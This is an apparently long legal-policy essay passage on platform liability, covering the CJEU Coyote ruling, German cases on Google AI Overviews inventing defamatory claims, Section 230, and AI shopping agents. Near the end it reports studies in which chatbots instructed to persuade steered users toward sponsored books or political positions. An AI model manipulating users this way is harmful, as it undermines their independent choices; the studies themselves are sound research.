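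In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song came closer to the plaintiffs' idea of compulsion. They gave about 2,000 Americans incentives to cut their phone use or a tool for limiting it, and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use. On this estimate, many people use these apps more than they want to. The estimate depends on an economic model, and it does not separate the effect of infinite scroll from the effect of always having a phone within reach.

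### From an average to one person

An average shift of two points among 100 people could mean that everyone moved two points, or that five people moved 40 points and the other 95 did not move. A company could use the small average to argue that its feed is harmless, but in the second case it would be wrong about the five people who moved, and they are the most likely to sue.

A real increase in risk may also fail to prove one person's case. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 girls develop an eating disorder while using an app without a certain feature, and 150 do with it. The feature is responsible for 50 of the 150 cases. If a girl who falls ill knows nothing else about her own case, the chance that she is one of the 50 is one in three, but civil courts usually require more than one in two. If the feature multiplies the risk by R, the share of cases due to it is (R − 1)/R, here 0.5/1.5, which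 exceeds one half only when the feature more than doubles the risk.

This calculation can understate the harm because it counts only girls who would otherwise have stayed well. A feature might also make an illness worse or bring it on two years earlier. Evidence about the particular girl can raise or lower the estimate. Her lawyers could show that she opened the app at 3 a.m. mostly after notifications, or that she recovered when her parents took the phone away and relapsed when they gave it back. The company could show that she was already ill before she opened an account. The Los Angeles jury had to weigh this kind of evidence.

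Averages help the Buffalo plaintiffs even less. They would have needed evidence that the features raised the risk of mass murder, and such attacks are so rare that an experiment would need an impossibly large number of users to detect a difference. A change of a few points on a feeling thermometer is no substitute for that evidence. The diary was better evidence because Gendron connected his state of mind with his phone, though a murderer's explanation of his own crime is not very reliable.

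A designer or regulator can act without identifying the victims. In the invented example, 50 extra illnesses per 10,000 girls are a good reason to remove the feature, even if no single girl could win in court on the statistics alone. Platforms can also find such effects much more easily than outside researchers, because they routinely test new features on randomly chosen users. A company that tested autoplay this way could check whether the group that had it slept less. Plaintiffs who get past a motion to dismiss can demand those results, but the Buffalo families did not get that far.

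## Coyote System: the European test of control by algorithm

European judges instead ask whether ranking gives a host control over the content it stores. Under EU law, a host can rely on its exemption from liability only if it neither knows about illegal content nor controls what it stores. On 16 June 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on when an algorithm amounts to control, in a case about an app that warns drivers of police checks.

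### A map made from drivers' reports

Coyote System is a French company whose app shows drivers what is happening on the road ahead. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 18 September 2025* (Szpunar, 2025) contains the fullest public account of how the app works. An Advocate General advises the CJEU's judges before they rule, but the advice is not binding.

A driver who passes a police check presses an icon for that kind of event and can add a message or photograph. The app immediately sends the report to all other users without anyone at Coyote reading it first. Drivers who reach the spot and see no police can press another icon to dispute the report. An algorithm merges overlapping reports and removes a report once enough drivers have disputed it. De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, a law firm's note, describes an algorithm that filters out unconfirmed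 reports, but Szpunar, drawing on Coyote's own evidence, writes that an unconfirmed report stays up unless drivers dispute it.

French law allows the authorities to order these warnings switched off around a particular check. The order can last up to two hours for alcohol and drug tests and up to 12 hours for other operations, such as a search for a wanted criminal. It can cover roads within 10 kilometres of the check, or two kilometres in a built-up area. Breaking the order carries up to two years in prison and a €30,000 fine.

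Coyote asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to annul the decree behind these orders. It argued, among other things, that it could comply only by monitoring everything its users sent. The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor on hosts and certain other intermediaries, so the CJEU had to consider whether Coyote was a host. Linklaters' *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* notes that the French court had not specifically asked about the hosting exemption.

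### What counts as control

The judges held that knowledge and control are separate grounds for losing the exemption. Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026) quotes their ruling that a service in control of stored information loses the exemption "even if it does not become aware of that information" because software processes it. A company therefore cannot defend itself merely by showing that no employee looked at a post. It loses the exemption if it fixed in advance, through its algorithm, the conditions on which information is distributed, even if it promoted, altered or deleted nothing by hand.

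According to the CJEU's official press release, *Information society services* (2026), a service has control if it uses an algorithm to determine "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" it rebroadcasts users' information. Someone who read only the press release could conclude that a service loses its exemption if it presents any ranked list.

The judgment is narrower than the press release, which omits two limits on the test. According to García Vidal's close paraphrase in *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State* (2026), the algorithm must do more than categorise and index information to make it more accessible, and it must make its choices "in the interest of the operator or its service". The *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (CJEU, 2026), by the court's own research staff, includes the exception for categorising and indexing but omits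 the operator's interest.

Coyote had argued that its users "generate, classify, modify and remove reports from start to finish". Szpunar answered that the company programs the rules that determine how users' reactions count. Suppose six drivers pass the site of a reported check, and four dispute the report while two confirm it. An app that removes a report after three disputes would take it down, but an app that removes a report only when disputes outnumber confirmations by three would leave it up. The drivers press the same icons in both cases, so the difference comes from the company's rule.

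The judges left the Conseil d'État to decide whether Coyote's algorithm amounts to control. The answer will not affect the complaint about monitoring, because the judges also held that the French orders would be compatible with the ban on general monitoring even if Coyote were a host. When an order covers one check, on specified roads, for a few hours, software can block the relevant reports without anyone assessing the rest. The ruling on monitoring therefore did not depend on the passage about control that worries social media companies.

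Szpunar had argued that the app was not hosting, because it turns many reports into a single picture of the traffic, a new "information layer" in which no driver's contribution is identifiable. The judges did not adopt that distinction, which would have limited the ruling to services that blend contributions into something new. German courts have considered a similar kind of blending in cases about AI summaries.

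### From eBay to YouTube

The idea that a host can lose its exemption through an "active role" predates most recommender feeds. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the cosmetics company sued over listings that infringed its trade marks. As Szpunar recounts, the CJEU held that a marketplace loses the exemption if it optimises how particular offers look or promotes them, because it is then no longer neutral between the seller and potential buyers. It does not lose the exemption merely by storing sellers' offers, setting its terms, taking payment and giving customers general information.

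In 2009, Advocate General Poiares Maduro suggested another test in *Google France*, a case about Google's search advertisements. He thought that Google's ordinary search results were neutral because their order depended on relevance to the query, not on Google's interest in any particular site. The judges did not expressly adopt this reasoning. The reference in *Coyote* to the operator's interest looks like a partial return to it.

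*YouTube and Cyando* (2021) is harder to fit with the new test. Rights holders had sued YouTube and a file-hosting company, Cyando, over pirated uploads. The CJEU held that a platform does not have knowledge of specific illegal content merely because it indexes uploads automatically, offers a search function and recommends videos according to users' profiles or preferences. EU legislators later wrote this into the preamble of the Digital Services Act. Yet a platform that recommends videos by preference uses an algorithm to decide what people see and in what order.

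The two judgments can be reconciled by reading *YouTube and Cyando* as about knowledge and *Coyote* as about control. EFF, the digital rights group, accepts that the earlier case was mainly about knowledge. But this reading would leave the earlier ruling with little practical value, because YouTube could show that recommending a video gives it no knowledge of the video and still lose the exemption because recommending it counts as control.

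Szpunar read *YouTube and Cyando* more generously. A host's knowledge of specific illegal content matters only if its service is neutral to begin with, so the judges must have thought that a service could recommend content and remain neutral. He inferred that it may do so if it does not remove or hide other content. On this reading, YouTube's home page keeps the exemption because users can still search for everything else, while Coyote's app loses it because a disputed report disappears.

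This is probably the most workable reconciliation, but it doesn't match the wording of *Coyote*, which covers the order of priority as well as removal. It also depends on a distinction that matters less in practice than it seems to, because few people will ever see a video that can be found only by typing its exact title.

EFF argues instead that a service should lose the exemption only if it makes the content its own, borrowing the phrase "intellectual control" from the Advocate General's opinion in *YouTube and Cyando*. Deciding how content appears would not be enough. This test would protect most feeds, but it is hard to reconcile with *L'Oréal v eBay*, where promoting a seller's offer was enough to remove the exemption even though the seller had written it.

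### Partner channels and personal data

A month after *Coyote*, the CJEU applied the knowledge ground to YouTube in *AGCOM v Google*, which involved Italy's communications regulator and videos advertising gambling. YouTube shares advertising revenue with some creators through its Partner Programme. According to *EuGH* (2026), a summary by the German legal site kanzlei.biz, the judges held that a platform cannot rely on the exemption if it shares revenue with a channel's owner and reviews the channel's main content in the process, because the review gives it concrete knowledge. Neutral storage of gambling advertisements still falls under the e-Commerce Directive.

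EFF objects that the judges inferred knowledge of specific illegal content from a check on eligibility. That inference is stronger for a channel devoted to online casinos, where a reviewer can hardly miss the gambling, than for a cookery channel, where the reviewer may never see the one video in which the cook recommends a betting site. The ruling may also discourage platforms from looking closely at the people they pay.

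The AGCOM ruling does not depend on ranking. YouTube might use the same recommender system for a partner's video and for one by an amateur with 40 subscribers, yet have knowledge only of the partner's video.

In *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, the hosting exemption did not protect a Romanian classified site even though a user had written the advertisement at issue, which falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. Loschelder's *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026) reports that the site removed the advertisement after a complaint, but the content had already spread across the internet. The CJEU held that Russmedia and the advertiser were joint controllers under data protection law.

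A "controller" in that sense is someone who decides why and how personal data are processed, which differs from "control" over stored information in *Coyote*. A host normally has to act once it learns of illegal content, but Russmedia, as a controller, had duties before it published the advertisement, including checking whether sensitive details came from the person they described. EFF objects that such checks require a site to monitor its users more closely, which itself harms privacy. *Responsibility in the Platform Quadrangle* (Mast, 2026) responds to the ruling by arguing for a balance between the rights of four parties: those who post, the service, those whom a post affects and those who want to read it.

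### Four ways to order the same listings

Suppose a marketplace stores 400 listings for second-hand heaters, one of them for a counterfeit with a forged safety label. The seller wrote the listing and nobody at the marketplace has looked at it, so the company has no knowledge of the counterfeit and its exemption depends on whether it has control. The table applies the *Coyote* test to four ways a buyer might come across the counterfeit.

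| System | What decides the order | More than indexing? | Whose interest does the order serve? | Hosting exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical index | The seller's name | No | Anyone looking for a listing | Almost certainly kept |
| Relevance search | The match with the buyer's words | Usually not | Mainly the buyer's | Probably kept |
| Engagement feed | Predicted clicks and time spent | Yes | Largely the marketplace's | In serious doubt |
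| Paid auction | Sellers' bids | Yes | The marketplace's and the highest bidder's | Probably lost |

Even the alphabetical index affects what people buy. If buyers stop looking after the first page, a seller called Aardvark Heating will do better than one called Zenith simply because of its name. But the marketplace did not choose that result for its own benefit. The European test mainly concerns who chose the rule and for whose benefit, so it is a poor measure of how strongly a service influences its users.

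Relevance search is safe only as long as the software measures relevance. Suppose listing A scores 90 for matching the buyer's words and listing B scores 80. The marketplace then adds 15 points for sellers who pay for its delivery service, as B's seller does, so B comes first with 95. The search box looks the same, but the marketplace is now doing more than indexing, and doing so in its own interest. Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026), written by a law firm for trade mark owners, suggests checking whether commissions, conversion rates or advertising revenue affect a ranking.

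The words "or its service" cause a problem because an honest search function also benefits the marketplace by bringing satisfied buyers back. If that counts as the interest of the service, nearly every useful algorithm meets this part of the test, and operators can rely only on the exception for indexing. It would be more sensible to ask whether the operator would choose a different order if it cared only about helping users find what they want. The delivery bonus would then count as serving the operator's interest, but plain relevance search would not.

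On this reading, Coyote's algorithm might not amount to control, because drivers want the app to remove false reports just as much as the company does. The judges left that conclusion open, although the general tone of their ruling suggests that they did not expect it.

The engagement feed is the most contested of the four. A platform can say that it shows people what they like, and that *YouTube and Cyando* protects recommendations based on preferences. In California, TikTok and other companies resisted the idea that their feeds merely reflect users' interests, because they wanted constitutional protection for speech, but in Europe that description would help them more. Predicted clicks and time spent can differ from what users want, however, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's findings on self-control suggest. A platform funded by advertising gains from the extra time whether or not users want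 to spend it. A commentary carried by State of Digital Publishing argues that *Coyote* helps claimants most where a recommender repeatedly pushes harmful material because it drives engagement.

Paid auctions serve the operator's interest more clearly, since the marketplace sells the top place to whoever offers the most. But in *Google France*, Google ordered advertisements partly by what advertisers paid, and the CJEU did not think payment alone was enough for it to lose the exemption. After *Coyote*, a claimant can reply that they object to the algorithm that turns payment into priority, not to the payment itself. That seems the better argument under the new test, although the judgment is not a ruling on auctions.

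### If nearly every service ranks

Most large services that carry users' posts run something like the third or fourth system, often alongside the second. Linklaters thinks the hosting defence may become "largely nugatory" for many modern platforms. Put bluntly, it says, any automatic recommender or moderation system might end the defence. EFF says that during negotiations over the Digital Services Act, legislators rejected proposals to take the defence away from platforms that optimise, organise or promote content.

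The structure of that act strengthens the objection. The act defines an online platform as a kind of hosting service and places duties on online platforms that use recommender systems. If recommending content stopped a service from counting as a hosting service, those duties would apply to almost nobody, which legislators can hardly have intended.

In *Coyote*, the court interpreted the older e-Commerce Directive, so a court could in principle read the Digital Services Act differently. Dreyfus warns against presenting the judgment as a direct interpretation of the newer act. But under that act's preamble, a service also doesn't qualify for the exemption from liability if its active role gives it knowledge of or control over information, and EFF itself doubts that the judges would have decided differently under the new law.

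Supporters of the ruling can answer that a service without the exemption is not automatically liable. As Dreyfus explains, the preamble to the Digital Services Act makes explicit that the exemption only determines when a service cannot be held liable. A claimant still needs some other rule that makes the service liable. In the heater example, the brand's owner would have to show that the marketplace infringed its trade mark, and an injured buyer might have to prove negligence. The CJEU's press release overstates the ruling in its subheading, which states that services "are liable for the content and information they control".

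This answer is correct, but it doesn't remove the worry. The exemption is valuable largely because it lets a host predict the outcome of a claim without studying every member state's liability rules. A service outside the exemption also loses the protection against general monitoring duties, so a government could try to make the marketplace scan every listing, subject to other limits such as fundamental rights. A cautious company might delete lawful posts long before any court found it liable.

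A more promising answer is to judge each feature separately. On Dreyfus's reading, a platform can be a host for some features but not others. The marketplace would keep its exemption for storing the counterfeit's listing and letting buyers search for it, but not for pushing it into a feed. This is close to Judge Berzon's distinction between publishing a post and promoting it to particular people. Causation would still be difficult to settle in practice. If a buyer notices the heater in the feed and later finds it again through search, both features contributed to the purchase.

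A service that removes posts by algorithm is also deciding what its users see. *A Case Study of Judicial-Legislative Interactions* describes how the earlier cases on active roles created uncertainty for hosts that investigated content on their own initiative. The Digital Services Act now provides that a service does not lose the exemption solely because it looks for and removes illegal content in good faith. This protects a marketplace that looks for counterfeits. It would not obviously protect an app like Coyote's, because a mistaken report of a police check is not illegal. The same is true of a platform that demotes spam or dull posts.

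National courts will have to work out much of this, starting with the Conseil d'État's assessment of Coyote's own algorithm. Legislation could also settle it. EFF fears that the European Commission will write a broad version of the ruling into law, as EFF says it did with part of a privacy judgment in its digital omnibus proposal. The Commission could instead use legislation to spell out the two limits missing from the press release.

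## Google's AI Overviews: when a summary of sources becomes the provider's statement

Szpunar's idea was that a service no longer counts as a host once it blends users' contributions into something new. That idea did not decide the *Coyote* case, but it fits AI search summaries better than traffic maps, because a summary can include a claim that appears in none of its sources. In 2026, courts in Munich and Berlin considered whether Google is responsible for such summaries.

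### From question to answer

Google's AI Overview is a short text above the ordinary search results, and Google's AI Mode also takes follow-up questions. Both are retrieval-augmented assistants. The regional court LG Berlin II (2026) explains that they generate a new text for every query, based on pages the search engine has found relevant. The same question may therefore get a different answer next time.

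Designs vary, but an assistant that answers the parent's question about a safe heater for a child's bedroom typically works in six steps:

1. **Rewrite the query.** Software turns the question into one or more searches. "Best safe heater for nursery" will mostly find buying guides, while "heater fire risk bedroom" will find more advice from fire services. The parent usually doesn't see which one the software used.
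2. **Retrieve.** The software pulls perhaps 200 passages from an index. Many systems represent the query and each passage as lists of numbers and fetch the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. A page missing from the index cannot influence the answer.
3. **Rank.** A program scores the passages and sorts them. The score may reflect relevance alone, or also the site's reputation, the page's age or, in principle, a payment.
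4. **Select.** The language model receives only the top few passages, say eight, partly because longer inputs cost more.
5. **Compose.** The model writes an answer that uses some of the eight passages and ignores others. "Some buyers report overheating" and "known for overheating" could both come from the same two reviews.
6. **Cite.** The model or a separate program attaches links. A link can lead to a page that does not support the sentence beside it.

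Suppose six of the eight passages advise against fan heaters in children's rooms, and two praise a particular fan heater. An answer based only on those two could be accurate in every sentence and link correctly to both, so anyone who checked it against its links would find nothing wrong. An inspector would need all eight passages to notice the omission, and might miss it even with the full 200 if the rewritten query had been limited to buying guides.

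### The Munich judgment

In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes". The Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) describes two such overviews, which linked the publisher to subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never took place and frequent name changes. One of them also named a related company. The text also gave advice, including "If you receive unjustified demands, do not pay" (translated by the law firm SKW Schwarz in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged*, 2026).

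The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about other businesses, did not mention the publisher. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with those businesses. The system had probably retrieved a page about a similar-looking company and merged information about the two companies.

The publisher complained by e-mail on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed the publisher to an online form. The publisher filled in the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Some later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

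German law distinguishes between directly causing an interference and contributing to someone else's. Search engines normally fall into the second category and must act only once they learn of a violation that is obvious at first glance. Google argued that this rule protected it because the overview only displayed other people's information and its links made that clear to users. Google also submitted negative reviews from the publisher's customers.

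On 28 May the court held Google directly responsible, mainly because the overview contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The overview also evaluated the search results in its own words and under its own headings, and only Google could influence the algorithms that did this.

The court explained why the usual leniency toward search engines did not apply. A search engine cannot investigate every website it lists, but Google could compare an overview with the pages it summarized. People need search results to navigate the internet, whereas an overview is optional and "channels" the answer through a system users cannot see.

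Users could check the links, but this did not help Google either. German courts already hold newspapers liable for a self-contained false claim on the front page, even if the article inside corrects it. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every source.

Its most persuasive argument concerns invented claims. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations, the publisher might have nobody to sue over a less obvious one, because the websites never made the accusation. This argument does not apply to a faithful summary of somebody else's false claim, since the injured party can still sue the person who made it.

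The judgment covers not only invented claims but also accusations that may have come from customer reviews, such as the one that the publisher failed to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. The court held that Google had made these accusations its own by rewording them, and that anonymous reviews did not prove them true. This could affect Google more than the ruling on the invented connection, because AI assistants summarise reviews all the time.

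The court issued an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat eight claims about the publisher and seven about its related company, as the two overviews presented them. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. The two overviews no longer appeared, but the court thought the software might generate them again. The court did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, suggests that the duty to investigate complaints about non-obvious violations may matter more in practice than whose statement an overview is.

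Google said on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). The company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors". The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* points out that Google did not explain how to tell those errors from the normal operation of AI Overviews.

### The Berlin judgment

Four days after the Munich ruling, the Berlin court rejected a perfume company's claims of trade mark infringement and unfair competition. The claims concerned answers about "scent twins", cheap perfumes that imitate famous ones. When users asked for imitations of a particular brand, AI Overviews and AI Mode named several sellers and linked to them.

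A business infringes an EU trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and has some control over that use. The court held that Google did neither. In its view, a reasonably attentive user would see the AI Overview as a new format for search results. The answers depended on what others had published, and the claimant had not shown that Google favoured its advertisers' sites.

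Advertisements labelled "Sponsored products" appeared above some of the overviews. The court treated them as separate from the text and held that Google's income from them did not make it a user of the marks.

SKW Schwarz thinks the two judgments need not contradict each other, while Grünecker thinks they take markedly different views of a search engine's role and prefers the Berlin court's. The results are compatible, because Google could be the author of an overview in defamation law without using a trade mark to sell anything. In the same way, a magazine that reviews imitation perfumes makes its own statements, and can be sued if they are false, but it is not advertising perfume of its own.

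The courts' descriptions of the technology are harder to reconcile. The Berlin judges wrote that Google has no influence over which sources its AI uses, while the Munich judges wrote that only Google can influence the algorithms. The Munich description is more accurate, because Google designs the steps that rewrite the query and then retrieve, rank and select the passages, even if nobody at the company picks a particular perfume seller. Szpunar gave much the same answer when Coyote argued that drivers controlled its map.

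The courts also disagree about what readers understand. According to the Berlin court, a typical user knows that the text summarises other websites, even without explicit references to them, while according to the Munich court, a typical user has no reason to doubt a complete answer. Both could be right about different people, but a reader who knows that a text is a summary still doesn't know whether it is accurate.

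### Section 230 and generated text

US courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects generated text, and the most prominent case so far, *Starbuck v. Google*, did not decide the question. Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, alleges that Google's AI produced 22 false statements about him between August and October 2025, including that he had committed sexual assault and had shot a man. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026).

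Google had argued only that Starbuck had not properly alleged damage, publication to other people or "actual malice". A public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Google did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams took no position on either point.

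The ruling is also weak evidence that Starbuck will win, because Delaware judges let a case proceed if success is possible. For example, Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted this for now, but if the chatbot made up criminal records, it may also have made up this number. Starbuck's better evidence is that he wrote to Google's legal department before the 22 statements appeared. If the letters identified the same falsehoods, Google may have known about them and done nothing.

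Adams also postponed the question of Google's accuracy warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because of such warnings, but only after both sides had gathered evidence. The Munich court noted that the overview itself contained no warning that it might be unreliable. It did not have to decide whether Google was at fault, because this kind of German injunction does not require fault.

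*Wolf River v. Google* is closer to the Munich case. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had backed out after reading on Google that the state attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. The company puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. In January 2026 a federal judge held that Google had waited too long to move the case out of state court (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). That ruling did not address Section 230 either.

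A federal judge in California did address it in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about advertisements. Scammers had used fake endorsements from business celebrities on Facebook and Instagram to get investors to buy a Chinese penny stock (The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026)). The investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had generated text and images for the advertisements. In March 2026 Judge Seeborg held that, if this was true, Section 230 did not protect Meta.

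On the same day, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms* (2026), he dismissed a related suit by financial professionals whose identities the scammers had used, but allowed them to amend it. The law firm Finnegan explains that the professionals had alleged that Meta spread the fraudulent advertisements, but not that it helped create them. The March ruling let the investors in *Bouck* continue their case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). But Seeborg rejected their argument that targeting them by race or national origin broke a California anti-discrimination law, as Goldman explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). The law firm Katten stresses in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that the March ruling assumed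 the allegations were true and does not bind other courts.

The main argument for immunity is that a generative tool is neutral. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for Katten, point out that its output depends on what the user enters and that it works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. This is a better defence for Meta's advertising tools than for AI Overviews, because a scammer who asks for a fraudulent advertisement supplies at least the fraud, while the lawsuit that Google's AI allegedly invented did not come from anything Wolf River's customers entered.

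Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, argues that immunity would leave victims with nobody to sue, since no human made the false claim. Baughman represents Starbuck, but Volokh and Bambauer (2026), two law professors, also conclude that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The opposing argument is that a chatbot only recombines what people have written. Baughman, drawing on Volokh, replies that human authors also recombine words they have encountered and are still liable for the result.

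Section 230 probably protects an assistant's provider when the assistant quotes a reviewer's false claim that a heater maker faked its safety tests. If the assistant makes that claim and no review mentions faked tests, the provider has little basis for claiming immunity. The hard cases are summaries that alter a source without inventing anything outright. Suppose six reviewers complain of a burning smell and the assistant calls the heater "a proven fire hazard". Under the material contribution test from *Roommates.com*, a court would have to decide whether the change of wording made the statement defamatory. It probably did, because the reviewers described a smell from their own heaters, while the assistant claimed there was proof that the product is a fire hazard.

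### Who checks the sources?

These disputes are mostly about false statements. Readers can discover some of these by opening the sources, but few seem to do so. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 15 percent of visits to pages without an AI summary. On pages with one, they did so in 8 percent of visits, and clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of those visits.

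Pew did not assign summaries at random. Google shows them more often for some kinds of question, including ones that a short text can answer, so people might have clicked less on those pages even without a summary. The 1 percent figure does not depend on comparing pages with and without summaries, and it supports the Munich court's view that readers rarely check the sources. A comment on the ruling from UTS (2026), an Australian university, notes that summaries also reduce visits to news websites. If those sites publish less as a result, later summaries will have less material to draw on.

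Readers can also miss a commercial slant. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot with no advertisements, with unlabelled product advertisements in its answers, or with labelled ones. Participants had trouble noticing the advertisements and rated answers containing unlabelled advertisements higher. Once the researchers told them about the advertisements, they called the practice manipulative and intrusive. The experiment did not measure whether participants bought more of the advertised products. Researchers could test this by randomly varying which of two equally suitable heaters a chatbot recommends, much as Expedia randomized the order of its hotels.

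A chatbot's political slant can change what people decide. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) asked 299 Americans to form views on unfamiliar policies and divide a city budget. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to lean left, lean right or stay neutral. They tended to move toward the chatbot's position, even when it conflicted with their own party's. Those who knew more about AI seemed to move slightly less. Because the bias was deliberate, the size of the effect doesn't show how much ordinary assistants influence people.

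Some companies have promised to keep advertising out of their answers. When OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that the ads would not influence answers and would appear below them with a clear label. It also ruled out ads for users under 18 and near sensitive topics such as health and politics. The following month, Anthropic said that its assistant, Claude, would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its responses.

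OpenAI's rules would prevent the kind of advertising that Tang and colleagues tested. But outsiders cannot easily check whether an answer is independent of advertising. The perfume company in the Berlin case lost partly because it could not show that Google favoured its advertisers, and Google holds most of the evidence on that point. OpenAI could produce better evidence by comparing answers to the same questions before and after a company starts buying advertisements, using a similar company that buys none as a control.

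### A true answer that leaves things out

The fan heater answer would be hard to challenge in court, since its sentences are accurate and its two links work. Defamation law protects the person or company that a statement is about, so it does not help a parent who reads a one-sided answer. Nor does it allow the makers of safer heaters to sue over an answer that leaves them out.

Even a company that the answer mentions usually has to accept true statements about itself, the Munich court said. The court refused to ban the claim that the publisher sold subscriptions in a dubious way, because the overviews had not said this and readers could at most infer it. German courts can ban an implied claim only if it is a claim of fact that the text forces on the reader. An answer that said "This company recalled 300 heaters last year" would probably be allowed, even if it left out that the company's competitors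 had recalled thousands.

Even if the answer counts as Google's own statement, or Google controls it under the *Coyote* test, the parent still needs a legal claim. If the heater starts a fire, that claim might be negligence. The parent would then have to show that a reasonable provider would have included the warning and that reading it would have changed the purchase.

Consumer law is more promising, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers misleading omissions and undisclosed payment for higher search rankings. If the maker of the fan heater had secretly paid for the recommendation, the answer would probably break those rules. Without a payment, the case is weaker. The Berlin court held that Google's answers promoted the imitation perfumes only incidentally, since the sellers paid nothing to be named, and that Google was not engaging in a commercial practice on the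 sellers' behalf. A court that took the same approach to the directive might never consider what the answer left out. Consumer law usually offers even less when the reader is not buying anything, as with a question about a vaccine or an election.

So a selective answer can create legal liability, but it is unlikely to when nobody has paid for it and nobody has been injured. Some of this freedom is justified, because every summary leaves things out, and a provider that risked a lawsuit over each omission would have to reproduce its sources in full.

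A narrower duty could apply to omissions that would probably change what a reader does. The provider would keep the passages the model received so an inspector could compare them with the answer after a complaint. It could also tell readers when the sources disagree, which would hardly lengthen an ordinary recommendation. For example, the answer could read, "Two of the eight sources recommend this heater, but the other six advise against fan heaters in children's rooms."

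## Shopping agents that choose and buy for the user

A one-sided answer about heaters still leaves the parent to decide what to buy, but a shopping agent can make that decision too. Suppose the parent asks three services to "find a safe heater for a child's bedroom, under £80." The first lists eight heaters, the second recommends one, and the third buys one and emails the receipt.

### List, recommend or buy

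| Service | What the system settles | What it leaves to the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Lists eight | Which eight heaters appear, and in what order | Comparing them and choosing one, or none |
| Recommends one | Which heater to propose, and what to say about it | Accepting the proposal or searching again |
| Buys one | Which heater, from which shop, at what price | Wording the request, and perhaps returning the heater |

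*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) classifies such services by who selects the product. In "assistance", the AI narrows the options and the consumer picks one. In "delegation", the AI picks, even if the consumer must still approve the purchase. By this definition, an agent that fills the basket and waits for the parent to press "confirm" has already chosen the heater. A single service can do both. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, for example, compares products for customers and also places routine orders.

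An experiment could measure how much users still decide when an agent picks a product and asks them to confirm it. The agent could propose heater A to 100 parents and heater B to another 100, with parents assigned to the groups at random. If 90 in each group press "confirm", the agent almost entirely determines which heater people get. If 90 confirm A but only 30 confirm B, the parents are still judging for themselves.

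Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a related experiment in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers each picked a book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With a search engine that moved sponsored books up the results, 22.4 percent of participants picked one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 percent did, not a significant increase over the search engine. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to take sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2 percent. Replacing the list with a chatbot changed little without that instruction, so the number of options on the screen doesn't fully show who is choosing.

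Users can sometimes do worse by making the final choice themselves. In Guo and colleagues' model, people who compare two products give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality. In an invented example, heater A is worth £100 to a parent and used to cost £61, a gain of £39. An assistant now shows the parent the two best heaters on the market. A costs £60, and B is worth £85 and costs £47, so A is still the better buy, with a gain of £40 against £38. But A looks expensive next to B, and if this leads the parent to discount quality by a fifth, A seems to offer a gain of £80 − £60 = £20 and B a gain of £68 − £47 = £21. The parent switches to B and ends up £1 worse off than before, even though the assistant ranked both heaters correctly and A had become cheaper. An agent that bought the best heater for the parent would have avoided this.

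A shopping agent may be able to choose well and still lack permission to buy. For example, a parent who once remarked that oil-filled radiators seem safest has expressed a preference but has not told anyone to order one. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a ladder of actions: recommending, shortlisting, filling a cart, checking out and purchasing. In one safeguard, a second, cheaper model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information. The agent must stop and ask for confirmation unless that model finds them sufficient.

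### What AI buyers respond to

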